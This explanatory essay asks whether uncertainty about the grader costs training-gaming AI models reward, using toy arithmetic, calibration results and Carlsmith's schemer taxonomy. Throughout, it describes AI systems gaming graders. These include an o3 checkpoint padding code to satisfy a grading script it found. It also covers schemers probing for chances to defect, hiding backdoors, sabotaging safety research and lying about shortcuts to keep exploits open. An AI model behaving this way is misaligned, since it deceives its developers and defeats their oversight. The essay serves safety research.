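# Uncertainty about the reward process as a performance cost for training-gaming models

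## What a training-gaming model has to work out

A training-gaming model is an AI model that understands it is in training and picks its outputs for the score they will get. It may do excellent work, because excellent work usually scores well. AI safety researchers study training-gaming because such a model can look exactly like a well-behaved one as long as good behaviour scores best, and may act very differently once other behaviour scores better.

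A training-gaming model has to work out what scores highly before it can aim for a high score, a step other models can skip. Developers seldom tell a model how they score it, and if it guesses wrong, it can lose reward that it would have got by simply doing the task. Training strengthens whatever earns reward, so a lasting disadvantage would make training less likely to produce training-gaming models, and an advantage would make it more likely.

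### Reinforcement learning in brief

Developers build a large language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Later stages shape how it uses that ability. The most relevant here is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a task and produces an output, which may be one short answer or a long series of actions such as editing files and running programs. A grader scores the output, and an algorithm then adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely.

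In a common setup, the model attempts the same task several times and the algorithm compares the attempts. If three of eight attempts succeed, the update makes the steps in those three more likely and the steps in the other five less likely. This repeats over many tasks.

The grader is the part of the reward process that scores an output. It can be a short program that checks the final number in a maths problem, or a set of tests that runs the code for a coding problem. Essays can't be checked this way, so developers often use a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate the text. The reward process also includes the human ratings and, in some cases, monitors that look for cheating.

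The score depends on what the model produces, and its reasons have no effect unless it writes them down and a monitor reads them. If one model submits working code to solve the user's problem and another submits the same code to get the points, both get the same reward and the algorithm strengthens both. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, starts from the problem that a model following the grader's judgment and one following the developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, extends the point to other motives. Models that aim at reward, long-run power or a patchwork of smaller goals can all converge on the best-rewarded behaviour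 in training, and then behave differently once deployed. In this literature, words such as "aims" and "wants" are shorthand for predictions about which outputs a model will produce as its situation changes.

This procedure doesn't require a model to reason about reward. As Højmark and colleagues note, a model can repeatedly score well without representing a grader, so whether a given model is a training-gamer is an empirical question.

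### Carlsmith's taxonomy

The standard vocabulary comes from *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether advanced AI systems might behave well in training to gain power later. Carlsmith uses "reward" loosely, for any feedback signal that training uses to update a model. In his account, a training-gamer understands the process that is training it and optimises for "reward on the episode". An episode is the period over which training actively pushes the model to do well, often a single task.

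Some training-gamers want reward for its own sake. Carlsmith calls them "reward-on-the-episode seekers", or terminal training-gamers. Instrumental training-gamers want reward as a means to some further end. The instrumental kind that most concerns him is the "schemer", which seeks reward in training to get power for itself or other AIs later. A schemer might reason that scoring well would keep training from changing its goals until it has more room to act on them.

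Two further kinds of model do not play the training game. A "training saint" pursues what Carlsmith calls the specified goal, the thing the reward process rewards. If training rewards a model for collecting gold coins, a training saint's goal is to collect gold coins. The other kind has a goal that is neither reward nor the specified goal but happened to score well in training. Højmark and colleagues give the example of an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game but learned to run to the right.

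A real model may not fit a single category. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour, and they treat it as a property of a model on a particular set of inputs. A model might go by the user's apparent satisfaction in ordinary conversation but reason about graders on coding tasks that resemble its training. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that focusing on reward alone is too narrow, because similar motives, such as a desire to influence how the deployed system behaves, are at least as plausible. During training, a model with most of these motives would still need a high score, so it would have to work out much the same thing as a model that seeks reward.

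### A coding agent and a wrong test

A coding agent, a model that writes and runs software, might be asked to write a function for an invoicing program that rounds amounts to the nearest whole pound, with halves going up, so that 2.50 becomes 3. After the agent submits its code, tests that it cannot see run the function on various amounts and compare the results with stored answers. The agent gets a reward of 1 if every result matches and 0 otherwise.

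The stored answers are right on most tasks of this sort and wrong on a few. The engineer who prepared the tests could easily introduce an error by generating the answers with Python's built-in rounding function, which rounds halves to the nearest even number. It rounds 3.5 to 4, as the instructions require, but it rounds 2.5 to 2. The stored answer for 2.5 then contradicts the instructions, and a correct function gets a reward of 0.

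The rounding task can have a sound version, where the stored answer for 2.5 is 3, and a flawed version, where it is 2. The instructions are identical in both.

A direct pursuer aims at the intended target, meaning what the developers want the model to do on the task, and does not reason about the grader. It writes a function that rounds halves up, which gets 1 on the sound version and 0 on the flawed version. Telling it more about the tests would not help, because it does not use that information.

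"Pursuing the target directly" can also mean pursuing the feature that in fact earns reward, errors included, and confusing the two meanings leads to mistakes in arguments about training-gaming. Carlsmith's training saint pursues the target in this second sense if one takes his definition literally. He identifies the specified goal, roughly, as the thing whose pursuit earns reward across a very wide range of hypothetical situations while the reward process stays the same, and a reward process with a wrong test in it rewards the wrong answer. (He grants that the specified goal is not always clear.) A model with that goal writes a function that returns 2 wherever 2 is the stored answer. Flawed grading therefore doesn't reduce its reward, as it does for the direct pursuer, which aims at what the developers meant.

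A model could come to pursue the rewarded feature out of habit, without thinking about graders. If many training tasks had stored answers from Python's built-in function, attempts that called the function would score higher than careful ones, and training would strengthen the habit of calling it whatever the instructions required. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* calls collections of such habits "kludges" and gives hardcoding the test cases and flattering the user as examples. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a LessWrong post, similarly distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Its author regards many irritating habits of current coding models as reflexes because they persist even after the user has made clear that they are unwelcome. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the Højmark study, objected in the comments that models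 do adapt to what they believe the grader wants. The author replied that they were already convinced of this. Both kinds of behavior seem likely to occur, perhaps in the same model.

Habits can fit only errors that recur in a recognisable form. A typing mistake in one stored answer gives a model no pattern to learn unless the same task is repeated many times. Without that repetition, a model could reach the rewarded answer only by forming a belief about that particular test. A habit can also lose reward when the test is correct, as with the model that always calls Python's built-in rounding function, which gets a reward of 1 on the flawed version of the rounding task and 0 on the sound one.

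### Three questions about the grader

A training-gamer reads the same instructions as the direct pursuer but has to work out more before it can act. It needs a belief about what its grader rewards, or a grader-belief. That belief has three parts, and the model can get any one of them wrong while getting the others right.

A training-gaming model has to work out whether a grader will score its output at all, because prompts can look alike in training, developers' evaluations and everyday use. Højmark and colleagues list three kinds of grader: a reward model in training, an evaluation grader in testing, and a monitor in deployment. A terminal training-gamer has reason to tailor its answer only if it believes one of them will score it. This is comparatively easy to judge in coding tasks, where unit tests (small automatic checks on pieces of a program) are a strong hint that something will check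 the result.

The model has to work out what kind of grader it faces. Hidden tests only run the code, so its comments and layout don't affect the score. A language model that reviews the code against written criteria may catch a function that breaks the instructions, and may also reward a clear explanation. A function that returns 2 for 2.5 scores 1 under the hidden tests of the flawed version, but a careful reviewer would mark it down.

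The model has to work out which answer the grader scores highest. It may be certain that hidden tests decide its reward and still not know the stored answer for 2.5. The instructions point to 3, but general knowledge of how engineers write tests suggests some chance of 2. To weigh the two, the model would need to know how often its developers let errors of this kind through, and the prompt doesn't include that information. Occasionally a model can read the grading code instead of guessing. Højmark and colleagues show an example in which a training checkpoint (a saved intermediate version) of OpenAI's o3 found a grading script in its workspace and added irrelevant text-processing code to its submission because the script checked for it.

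The written reasoning of real models contains all three questions. OpenAI, in the 2026 research post *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, gives the name metagaming to reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt, and prints excerpts from a late checkpoint of the same o3 training run, before any safety training:

- In a question-and-answer test that forbade the use of code, the model considered whether anyone could see it running code, decided that they could, and concluded that it had better obey.
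- In a test about falsifying records, it speculated that the scoring might use a language model to judge how believable its answer was, or might look for certain keywords.
- In a coding task that had no honest solution, it asked itself what hidden tests might check beyond the visible ones.

These are hand-picked examples from tests of misbehaviour. They show that a model can ask the questions, but not how often it answers them correctly. Reasoning about a grader doesn't by itself make a model a training-gamer, since the model can still do as the user asked. OpenAI also describes how a model can answer one question correctly and another wrongly. In an evaluation where the right behaviour is to refuse a dangerous instruction, a model may correctly recognise that developers are testing its alignment but wrongly conclude that following every instruction is the rewarded behaviour.

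Carlsmith treats knowledge of what training rewards as a single item, which makes it harder to see that a model can have part of that knowledge and lack the rest. His definition of situational awareness includes understanding that one is a model in training, "what the training process will reward", and the basic nature of the world. In the rounding task, a model can know that hidden tests decide its reward without knowing the stored answer for 2.5, which determines its reward on that task.

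Every model has to do some guesswork. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* argues that the idea of metagaming is suspect because any capable language model has to reason about where its input came from. This is partly right, since a direct pursuer also has to interpret its instructions. The invoicing request, for example, leaves open whether a refund of −2.50 should become −2 or −3. But the direct pursuer can stop once it has decided what the developers meant, while a training-gamer also has to work out whether the stored answers agree.

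### What the training-gamer submits

On the sound version, a training-gamer that trusts the tests writes the same code as the direct pursuer, rounding halves up, and scores 1. If it suspects that the engineer used Python's built-in function, it imitates that function and scores 0. On the flawed version, a training-gamer with the same suspicion scores 1. The direct pursuer scores 0, as does a training-gamer that suspects nothing or suspects some other mistake. When the two models are equally good programmers, the training-gamer can therefore do worse than the direct pursuer only on sound tasks and better only on flawed ones. Its overall result depends on how common each kind of task is and how well it tells them apart.

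A schemer and a terminal training-gamer with the same beliefs about the tests submit the same code, because a high score in training serves the schemer's later plans. Carlsmith suggests that the extra reasoning about those plans may slow the schemer down. The two models behave differently once the score no longer matters to the schemer's plans.

A training-gamer with no evidence about the stored answer can sensibly fall back on following the instructions. One commenter under *Models may behave differently in graded episodes* suggests more generally that, when graders are complex and prompts are realistic, the easiest way for a model to score well may be to assume that the grader rewards roughly what the user wants, and to do that. On both the sound and flawed versions of the rounding task, such a model writes the same function as the direct pursuer and gets the same reward.

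## What a wrong guess about the reward costs

A small illustrative model, made for this text with hypothetical numbers, can show when a training-gamer's gains on flawed tasks outweigh its losses on sound ones.

### Gains on flawed tasks and losses on sound ones

As in the rounding task, every task gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the grader accepts only one answer, which is the intended one if the grading is sound and a different one if it is flawed. The feedback error rate, ε, is the share of tasks with flawed grading. The direct pursuer and the training-gamer are equally skilled, and for simplicity, both always know the intended answer.

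The direct pursuer scores on every sound task and on no flawed one, so its average reward per task is

1 − ε

The training-gamer's reward depends on two more rates. The false suspicion rate, δ, is how often it departs from the intended answer on a sound task and so scores 0. The detection rate, d, is how often it finds the accepted answer on a flawed task and so scores 1. Its average reward per task is

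(1 − ε)(1 − δ) + εd

Subtracting the direct pursuer's reward from the training-gamer's leaves the gap between them:

εd − (1 − ε)δ

The training-gamer picks up εd on flawed tasks and throws away (1 − ε)δ on sound ones. It leads only when

ε/(1 − ε) > δ/d

The left side is the ratio of flawed tasks to sound tasks. With one flawed task for every 24 sound ones, the training-gamer scores higher only if it is more than 24 times as likely to find the accepted answer on a flawed task as to go wrong on a sound one. If no task is flawed, the gap is −δ, and the training-gamer can at best tie.

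Suppose the two models work through 1,000 coding tasks like the rounding task, and the training-gamer finds the stored answer on half of the flawed ones (d = 50%).

| Flawed tasks | False suspicion rate (δ) | Reward gained | Reward lost | Training-gamer's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 2% | 20 | 19.2 | +0.8 |
| 10 | 2% | 5 | 19.8 | −14.8 |
| 40 | 1% | 20 | 9.6 | +10.4 |

At a false suspicion rate of 2%, the two models break even at about 38 flawed tasks in 1,000. At 1%, they break even at about 20. A training-gamer that is right 98% of the time on sound tasks may sound reliable, but with only 10 flawed tasks it departs from the instructions to no purpose about 20 times and usefully only 5 times. Each useful departure earns one unit of reward and each false suspicion costs one, so the training-gamer comes out ahead when the useful departures outnumber the false suspicions. (If it departs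 on a flawed task and picks another wrong answer, it loses nothing, because the intended answer would have scored 0 as well.)

How much a gap in reward matters depends on how training selects between models. In what Carlsmith calls the "contributors to reward" frame, a property such as speed or simplicity matters only through its effect on reward, so we should expect the highest-scoring kind of model, apart from noise and slack in training. In his "extra criteria" frame, training also favours some properties for their own sake, so a simpler model might be selected despite a slightly lower score. The arithmetic here uses the first frame. Even in that frame, chance would typically shift the gap by 5 or 6 units in either direction over 1,000 randomly drawn tasks, which is enough to outweigh a lead of 0.8 but not a deficit of 14.8.

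Reasoning about the grader also takes time. A coding agent with a limited number of steps may run out of them, and some reward processes deduct reward for long reasoning. If k is the average reward per task that the training-gamer loses this way, the gap becomes

εd − (1 − ε)δ − k

A very small k can reverse a narrow lead. If k is 0.001, the training-gamer loses one unit over 1,000 tasks and goes from 0.8 ahead to 0.2 behind. It loses k on every task where it thinks about the grader, including the many where it concludes that it should follow the instructions.

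It's unclear how large k is in practice. *3 levels of threat obfuscation*, a post based partly on a conversation with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, considers whether schemers' extra thinking, which includes reasoning about their long-term plans, takes noticeably more computation. If it does, heavy optimisation would push against it. But the post is "less than convinced" that it does, because a model that already thinks a lot about its situation may need little extra effort. A terminal training-gamer would need extra thinking only about the grader.

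### Why calibrated beliefs prevent a loss

When 10 of 1,000 tasks are flawed, the training-gamer in the table keeps acting on its suspicions even though four out of five are wrong. A model that accurately estimated its chances of being right would stop acting on them.

The relevant property is calibration. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) defines a predictor as perfectly calibrated if, among all the cases to which it gives a certain probability, the event happens with that frequency. If a training-gamer is calibrated, then among the tasks where it puts the chance of a wrong stored answer at 60%, the stored answer is wrong on 60%. Being calibrated is much easier for the model than knowing the stored answers.

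A calibrated training-gamer that knows the intended answer as well as the direct pursuer does, and reasons about the grader at no cost, never earns less on average. To see why, suppose each task has two candidate answers, the intended one and a rival, and let p be the training-gamer's probability that the grader accepts the rival. It expects a reward of 1 − p from the intended answer and p from the rival. It picks whichever is larger, so its expected reward is max(p, 1 − p). This can't be smaller than 1 − p, because 1 − p is one of the two numbers it chooses between. Averaging over all tasks, which the letter E denotes, gives

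E[max(p, 1 − p)] ≥ E[1 − p]

So far this compares only the rewards the model expects. Because the model is calibrated, its probabilities match the real frequencies, so the left side is also its actual average reward. The average of p is the true share of flawed tasks, ε, so the right side is 1 − ε, the direct pursuer's reward. The same argument applies to tasks with many possible answers, because the intended answer is always one of the options.

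For example, suppose that 40 of 1,000 tasks are flawed and that 50 of the prompts contain a clue, such as a mention that the engineer wrote the reference solution in Python. Of those 50 tasks, 30 are flawed. A calibrated training-gamer puts the chance of a flaw at 60% on these tasks and about 1% on the rest. It gives the rival answer on all 50 and scores 30 on them, while the direct pursuer scores 20. Over all 1,000 tasks, the training-gamer scores 970 and the direct pursuer scores 960.

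Without the clue, the training-gamer can do no better than assign every task a 4% chance of being flawed. It then always follows the instructions, and both models earn 960. Gopalan and Hu use the same kind of predictor to show the limits of calibration. A forecaster that always predicts the average rate is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts give no information about any particular day. Calibration therefore keeps the training-gamer from earning less than the direct pursuer, but to earn more, the training-gamer needs information about which tasks are flawed. That information is easier to get when grading errors follow a pattern than when they are random.

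Poor calibration doesn't always reduce reward either. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, analyse a decision with the same structure, in which a person earns 1 for matching an unknown state of the world and 0 otherwise. The best choice changes when the probability crosses one half. In their example, a forecaster gives a probability of 40% when the true frequency is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%. The forecasts are always off by 20 percentage points, but a person who relies on them loses no reward, because each forecast is on the same side of one half as the true frequency.

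Exaggerated suspicion doesn't lower a training-gamer's score until it is strong enough to change the model's answers. Suppose 100 prompts contain a weak clue and 20 of those tasks are flawed. A training-gamer that puts the chance of a flaw at 40% is badly miscalibrated, but it still follows the instructions and scores 80 on these tasks. If it puts the chance at 60%, it gives the rival answer every time and scores 20. It follows the instructions on the other 900 tasks, 20 of which are also flawed, so its total is 900, compared with 960 for the direct pursuer.

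Hu and Wu also show that when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the loss from miscalibration is at most twice the average error in the probabilities. In the example, the error is 40 percentage points on a tenth of the tasks, or 4 points on average, so the loss over 1,000 tasks can be at most 80 units. The actual loss is 60. A training-gamer whose beliefs about its grader were off by half a percentage point on average could lose at most 10 units per 1,000 tasks this way.

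### An older result about free information

The inequality is a special case of a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967. In *The Value of Knowledge*, Skyrms presents it as a choice between acting now and running a free experiment first. Someone who acts now must pick the one act that does best on average across the possible results. Someone who waits can pick the best act for whichever result occurs, so their expected payoff is at least as high. Skyrms found a version of the argument in an unpublished manuscript that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s, and *Janina Hosiasson and the value of evidence* (2024) traces another early form to a 1931 paper. For a training-gamer, the clues in the prompt serve as the experiment.

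Skyrms points out that the theorem holds only if the experiment is free, performing it doesn't change anything that matters to the outcome, and the person is certain of drawing the right conclusions from the result and acting on them. He illustrates the second condition with a film scene in which Costello has to keep a match dry and makes sure it is dry by lighting it.

If a training-gamer does worse than a direct pursuer over a long period, one of the assumptions behind the calibration result must be false. Its beliefs may be miscalibrated badly enough to change its answers, or its reasoning may take too much time or compute. It may also be worse at the tasks themselves, whereas the proof assumes that it knows the intended answer equally well. If it got the intended answer right on only 99% of the tasks where the direct pursuer did, it would lose almost 10 units out of 960, far more than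 it gains in the closest case in the table.

Writers disagree somewhat about whether to expect a difference in skill. *Physics of RL* (2026), a blog post with a mathematical model of how reward-seeking emerges, treats succeeding with and without reasoning about reward as two separate skills. Practising one doesn't improve the other, so an AI could start with a disadvantage at either. The post calls this separation probably quite unrealistic and suggests that a better mathematical model would let reward-seeking benefit from ordinary skill at the task, which would reduce a training-gamer's handicap. One commenter asked for the mathematical model to include an explicit penalty for reward-seeking, arguing that reward-seeking isn't worth a penalty if it only draws on ordinary skill.

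*Physics of RL* also calls reward-seeking "always behaviorally fit", meaning that training always favours the behaviour it produces. A footnote limits this claim to models that are intelligent enough and have a reward function they can infer, and it sets aside penalties for long reasoning. These qualifications involve much the same factors as δ, d and k. Højmark and colleagues similarly say that "competent" reward-seekers may score as well as models that follow the developers' intent. The calibration result gives a minimum competence at which this would be true.

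### Partial credit, penalties and change during training

Real graders often give partial credit. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, the 2025 post that introduced that model, gives the example of a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model. Let G be the reward gained from a useful departure and L the reward lost to a false suspicion. The training-gamer then has the higher expected reward when εdG is greater than (1 − ε)δL, ignoring any reward lost to reasoning. If ten hidden tests each count for a tenth of the reward and only one of them involves a half, G and L are both 0.1. The gap in expected reward is then a tenth as large, but the break-even point is the same.

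The break-even point moves when G and L differ. A reward model that penalizes code for breaking the instructions reduces the gain on flawed tasks and increases the loss on sound ones. If L is twice G, a training-gamer with δ = 2% and d = 50% would need about 74 flawed tasks in 1,000 to break even, instead of 40. A calibrated training-gamer would become more cautious, departing from the instructions only when it was more than two-thirds sure of a flaw. It would never do worse than the direct pursuer on average, because it could still give the intended answer.

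The effect of a penalty for detected gaming depends on what triggers it. Suppose a monitor catches one in ten of the 20 useful departures in the table and cancels the reward. That removes 2 units and turns a lead of 0.8 into a deficit of 1.2. A calibrated training-gamer could allow for this risk and depart less often, but it couldn't avoid a penalty for the reasoning itself. For instance, if a monitor deducts reward whenever the model's written thoughts mention the grader, the model loses reward even if it then gives the intended answer.

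In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz describes a reader who is choosing between a crime novel and a biography and can first find out, for free, who the villain is. Knowing would spoil the novel, so the reader rationally prefers not to find out. Similarly, a monitor that penalises reasoning about the grader leaves the model worse off for that reasoning, whatever it then submits. This raises k in the formula.

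The formulas also treat ε, δ and d as fixed, although training changes the model. Højmark and colleagues note that reward-seekers can be mistaken about what graders reward and that continued training typically reduces such errors, which would lower δ. Training can also discourage a model from experimenting. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a model that developers catch and penalise a few times early on for a particular way of cheating. It may never try that method again, even if a subtler version would earn more reward. Its detection rate would then stay low because it had stopped experimenting.

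Training can change the direct pursuer too. The same post points out that when a well-meaning model loses reward for refusing to copy a wrong test answer into its code, it might come to believe that the developers want it to copy the answers, rather than start wanting to cheat. In the rounding example, the direct pursuer might conclude that its developers want halves rounded to the nearest even number. It would then score 1 on the flawed version of the task without reasoning about the grader.

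The result also depends on where training starts, which a comparison of average rewards ignores. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* simulates a model that can solve a task faithfully, for an average reward of 0.8, or use a hack that always earns 1. If the model is equally likely to try either at the start, training leads to the hack. If the hack is rare enough at first, training strengthens the faithful solution and only later moves on to the hack, because the size of each update depends on how often the model tries an option as well as on how much better than average it scores. When each update uses only a few attempts, some runs that start out favouring the faithful solution still end with the hack by chance.

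Geodesic chose a reward gap of 0.2 per task. A training-gamer that earns 0.8 units more over 1,000 tasks has a gap of 0.0008 per task. In the same equations, with two options and the same starting mix, the smaller gap would shift the balance between the options 250 times more slowly, so training might well end before the gap had much effect.

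## The case that guessing puts training-gamers at a disadvantage

If most grading is sound, most of a training-gamer's thinking about its grader can't raise its reward, and acting on a false suspicion lowers it. The thinking also uses up steps that could have gone into the task. A model that cares about its score may also be worse at the task than one that cares about doing it well.

Given the calibration result, training-gamers are at a lasting disadvantage only if their beliefs are badly calibrated, their reasoning uses significant resources, or they are less skilled at the tasks. There are arguments for each condition, but most concern schemers and apply only partly to terminal training-gamers.

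### The extra reasoning a schemer needs

Carlsmith argues that schemers have to do reasoning that other models can skip. He describes three kinds:

- Deciding to training-game. A schemer wants something that lies beyond the current episode, so it has to reason backwards from that goal to the conclusion that it should score well now. To do so it must predict whether a high score would protect its goals from change, and whether it will ever get a chance to take power.
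- Checking for chances to defect. The schemer has to recognise a real opportunity to escape or take over, while its developers may be staging fake ones to catch it.
- Early undermining. The schemer may work against its developers before any escape, for instance by hiding backdoors in code or sabotaging safety research. It then has to carry out the sabotage and also avoid getting caught.

Carlsmith thinks deciding to training-game is plausibly easy, but checking for chances to defect seems harder to him, at least for models only somewhat better than humans. He compares it to choosing the right moment to steal in a surveillance state where the police keep trying to trick people into crime and control much of what they see. A schemer that thinks too much about this loses reward because it isn't giving the task its full attention.

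Early undermining probably puts a schemer at the greatest disadvantage. A spy in the Manhattan Project can act exactly like a loyal employee unless they sabotage the project. A schemer that undermines early also loses reward whenever the sabotaged output scores lower. But early undermining is optional, because a schemer can wait for a clear opportunity to escape.

This disadvantage comes partly from deception in general. An innocent person can remember where they were on the night of a murder, while the murderer has to invent a story and keep it consistent. The extra effort matters most when time or compute is short. But Carlsmith notes that people often deceive each other successfully, and that an adult can easily bluff children in a game.

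### Ten steps in 10,000

Carlsmith also roughly estimates how much compute the decision to training-game takes. He imagines a model that handles each input in a single pass through 1,000 layers, with fewer than 10,000 sequential steps. He supposes that the decision takes at least ten of these steps and that the model can't start working towards reward until it has finished them. On these assumptions, the decision uses about 0.1% of the compute that could have gone towards getting reward.

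Carlsmith compares this cost with a possible advantage of schemers. Many long-term goals would motivate scheming, so training could select one that is simpler to store than, say, honesty. To estimate the saving, he assumes that a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent concepts as complex as honesty, and that it knows at least 10,000 such concepts. Each concept then takes up at most about a million parameters, or 0.0001% of the model. He suspects the true saving is much smaller, because a schemer has to understand honesty and reward anyway. It saves parameters only when turning a concept it already has into a goal, and he roughly estimates that saving at 50 parameters or fewer.

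Carlsmith thinks it would be strange if using 0.0001% fewer parameters outweighed using 0.1% more compute. But these are percentages of different things, so comparing them requires a judgment about how training trades parameters against compute.

Neither number measures lost reward. A model that gives up 0.1% of its compute could get the same score if it has compute to spare, but might fail a task it would otherwise have finished if it is close to its limit. The 0.1% therefore can't be used as a value for k, the average reward that a training-gamer loses by reasoning about the grader.

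Carlsmith calls the calculation "very initial and hazy". It covers only the decision to training-game, and it might not apply to models that can do some of this reasoning in parallel with the task, or that can remember the decision instead of making it again each time. A current model that writes out long reasoning before it answers could make the decision once and refer back to it.

Developers could also increase this disadvantage on purpose. They could put models under more time pressure, limit their compute, or make fake escape opportunities harder to distinguish from real ones. But the first two measures would also hurt a model's ordinary work, and Carlsmith says some such measures are close to just using less capable models.

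### Working out what earns reward

Carlsmith's list doesn't include inferring what the grader rewards. All three items concern a schemer's plans for later, which a terminal training-gamer doesn't have. It already wants reward, so it doesn't have to decide whether to pursue it and has no reason to wait for a chance to defect. (Carlsmith allows that it might try to escape or take over to get reward within an episode, especially a long one.) But it still has to work out what its grader rewards.

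| Question the model has to answer | Direct pursuer | Terminal training-gamer | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do the developers want? | Yes | Usually, as evidence about the grader | Usually, as evidence about the grader |
| What does the grader reward? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Why seek reward at all? | No | No | Yes |
| Is this a chance to defect? | No | No | Yes |
| How can it undermine the developers unnoticed? | No | No | Optional |

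When discussing simplicity, Carlsmith assumes that every kind of model, and training-gamers especially, will need to understand the specified goal and the reward process. This assumption supports his claim that a schemer's simpler goal saves few parameters. But neither of his estimates accounts for the need to work out what the grader accepts on a particular task.

Inferring what the grader accepts could easily take more reasoning than deciding to training-game. The decision is the same on every task, so a model can reuse it. What the grader accepts changes from task to task, so the model has to infer it again each time, unless training has taught it shortcuts. Carlsmith makes a similar point about schemers, which may have to check repeatedly for chances to defect. Time pressure would make inference about the grader a greater disadvantage for both terminal training-gamers and schemers, while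 better traps would mainly affect schemers.

### Believing that training is over

If a schemer wrongly concludes that training is over, it may start acting on its real goals and lose reward. Training would then weaken whatever led to the mistake. Developers who stage fake opportunities to escape are trying to provoke this error.

A model that wants reward for all of its copies, including those in later episodes, can lose reward in other ways. Suppose developers follow each coding task with a separate episode that rewards the model for admitting any shortcuts it took. A model that cares only about the current episode would admit a shortcut, but one that cares about later episodes might deny it so that developers don't remove the opportunity, and lose reward for lying. It might also avoid an obvious exploit that would earn reward, for fear of discovery, or use its steps to help other copies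 with their parts of a project when its reward depends only on its own part.

A model has fewer chances to make such mistakes if each training task is separate from the others. A cautious schemer can also avoid many of them by playing along until it has overwhelming evidence that training is over, but it then misses some real opportunities.

A terminal training-gamer can make a similar mistake. If it wrongly decides that nothing will score its output, it may leave the work unfinished and lose reward when hidden tests run. A direct pursuer rounds the invoices properly whether or not anyone is checking.

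### Two brick-stackers

Carlsmith's "not your passion" argument is about skill. He imagines two equally smart people who stack bricks for a million years. One really cares about making paperclips and stacks bricks for a large payment at the end, which will fund the paperclips. The other loves stacking bricks. Carlsmith would bet on the brick-lover to be the better stacker.

Someone who loves bricks would develop many small tastes and rules of thumb about them, and reasoning backwards from a distant payment may be a poor substitute. An AI's goals might also be a jumble of such tastes, with no clear distinction between what it wants and what it is good at. If so, a model whose tastes concern the task itself might perform better than one with a distant goal.

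Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt this argument. People have competing desires, such as sleep and pleasure, and few could stay committed to a payment a million years away, but an AI might have neither problem. People who work for purely instrumental reasons also often do very well. He calls the argument "fairly speculative" and adds, "I don't put much weight on it."

The argument is even weaker against terminal training-gamers. Carlsmith groups models that care about reward on the episode with models that care about the specified goal, because neither has to reason backward from a distant goal. One could argue that a coding agent that cares about good code will try its rounding function on negative amounts out of habit, while one that cares about its score will do so only if it expects the tests to include them. But if hidden tests often include negative amounts, training would teach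 both models to check. If a gap in skill remained, the training-gamer could lose its lead even if the gap were small, as in the earlier example.

### Simulating the grader or reporting what the model knows

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety group, examines a similar contest between two ways of answering questions. It describes an imaginary AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what the cameras will show after each possible plan and carries out a plan whose predicted video looks good to people. Under one such plan, a thief could take the diamond and leave the cameras showing a false picture. The AI would know about the theft, since it predicted the tampering, but people watching the video would not. The developers therefore train an added component, called the reporter, to answer questions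 such as whether the diamond is still there. They can train it only on cases simple enough for people to label.

A reporter could do well on those cases in two ways. A "direct translator" translates what the AI knows about the diamond into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer. The two agree whenever the person is right. If a thief fools the cameras so well that nobody could tell, the translator reports the theft and the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

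The human simulator resembles a terminal training-gamer because it models the person who supplies the labels, while the translator resembles a direct pursuer. Christiano and colleagues describe simulation as a "myopic" way of "playing the training game".

One of their proposals is to penalise computation. The simulator has to reproduce a person's reasoning about the whole scene to answer even a single question, while the translator may only need to look up something the AI has already worked out. If the translator uses less computation as a result, the penalty should lead training to select it.

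Christiano and colleagues also found a way this could fail. An AI might represent the vault as ten trillion variables, and finding the diamond among them could take a lot of computation. Translation may take more and more computation as the AI gets larger, while the computation needed to simulate a person depends mainly on how people picture the world. If the training questions don't require very difficult reasoning from the simulator, it could need less computation than the translator. Harder questions might restore the translator's advantage, and Christiano and colleagues considered this more promising than their earlier ideas.

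They also suggested checking a reporter's answers for consistency across many situations, which would force a simulator to keep its answers consistent. They suspected that it could cheat on these checks too, but called their argument for this "very far from watertight". Some later proposals would have judged a reporter partly by how well it predicted people on extra tasks. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* argued that training could produce a disguised simulator that does badly on those tasks. Where simulation is much simpler and faster than translation, a disguised simulator would also be simpler and faster than a translator.

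These counterexamples show that a penalty on computation can't guarantee a translator. They don't show that simulators usually need less computation, because the method is to reject a proposal if it fails in any plausible case, even an unlikely one. Christiano and colleagues do mention that simulation could take less computation in practice if the AI already has a good model of human behaviour that the reporter can reuse. This seems especially likely for language models, which learn to predict human writing. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) applies the distinction between translators and simulators to language models. It proposes conditioning them during training on the quality of their oversight, in the hope that they will later answer as they would for an ideal evaluator. A model trained this way would have less to guess about its grader.

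Wrong labels favour the simulator. If a person labels a stolen diamond as safe, the simulator copies the mistake and matches the label, while the translator reports the theft and is marked wrong. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume perfect labels, but they discuss how many errors a training method could tolerate if it otherwise favoured the translator. If 10,000 examples were enough to train the reporter, an error rate well below 1 in 10,000 would be acceptable. Getting a billion examples without an error would require a rate of about one in a billion. Two suggested remedies are to penalise only answers that a person is confident are wrong and to recheck the few examples that most influence the reporter.

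The worst-case analysis considers a simulator that is very good at predicting which mistakes people will make. In the earlier formula, its detection rate is close to 1 and its false suspicion rate is close to 0. A less accurate simulator would sometimes expect a mistake that the person didn't make, and lose reward on a correct label. The case for a disadvantage relies heavily on such errors, which this analysis largely leaves out.

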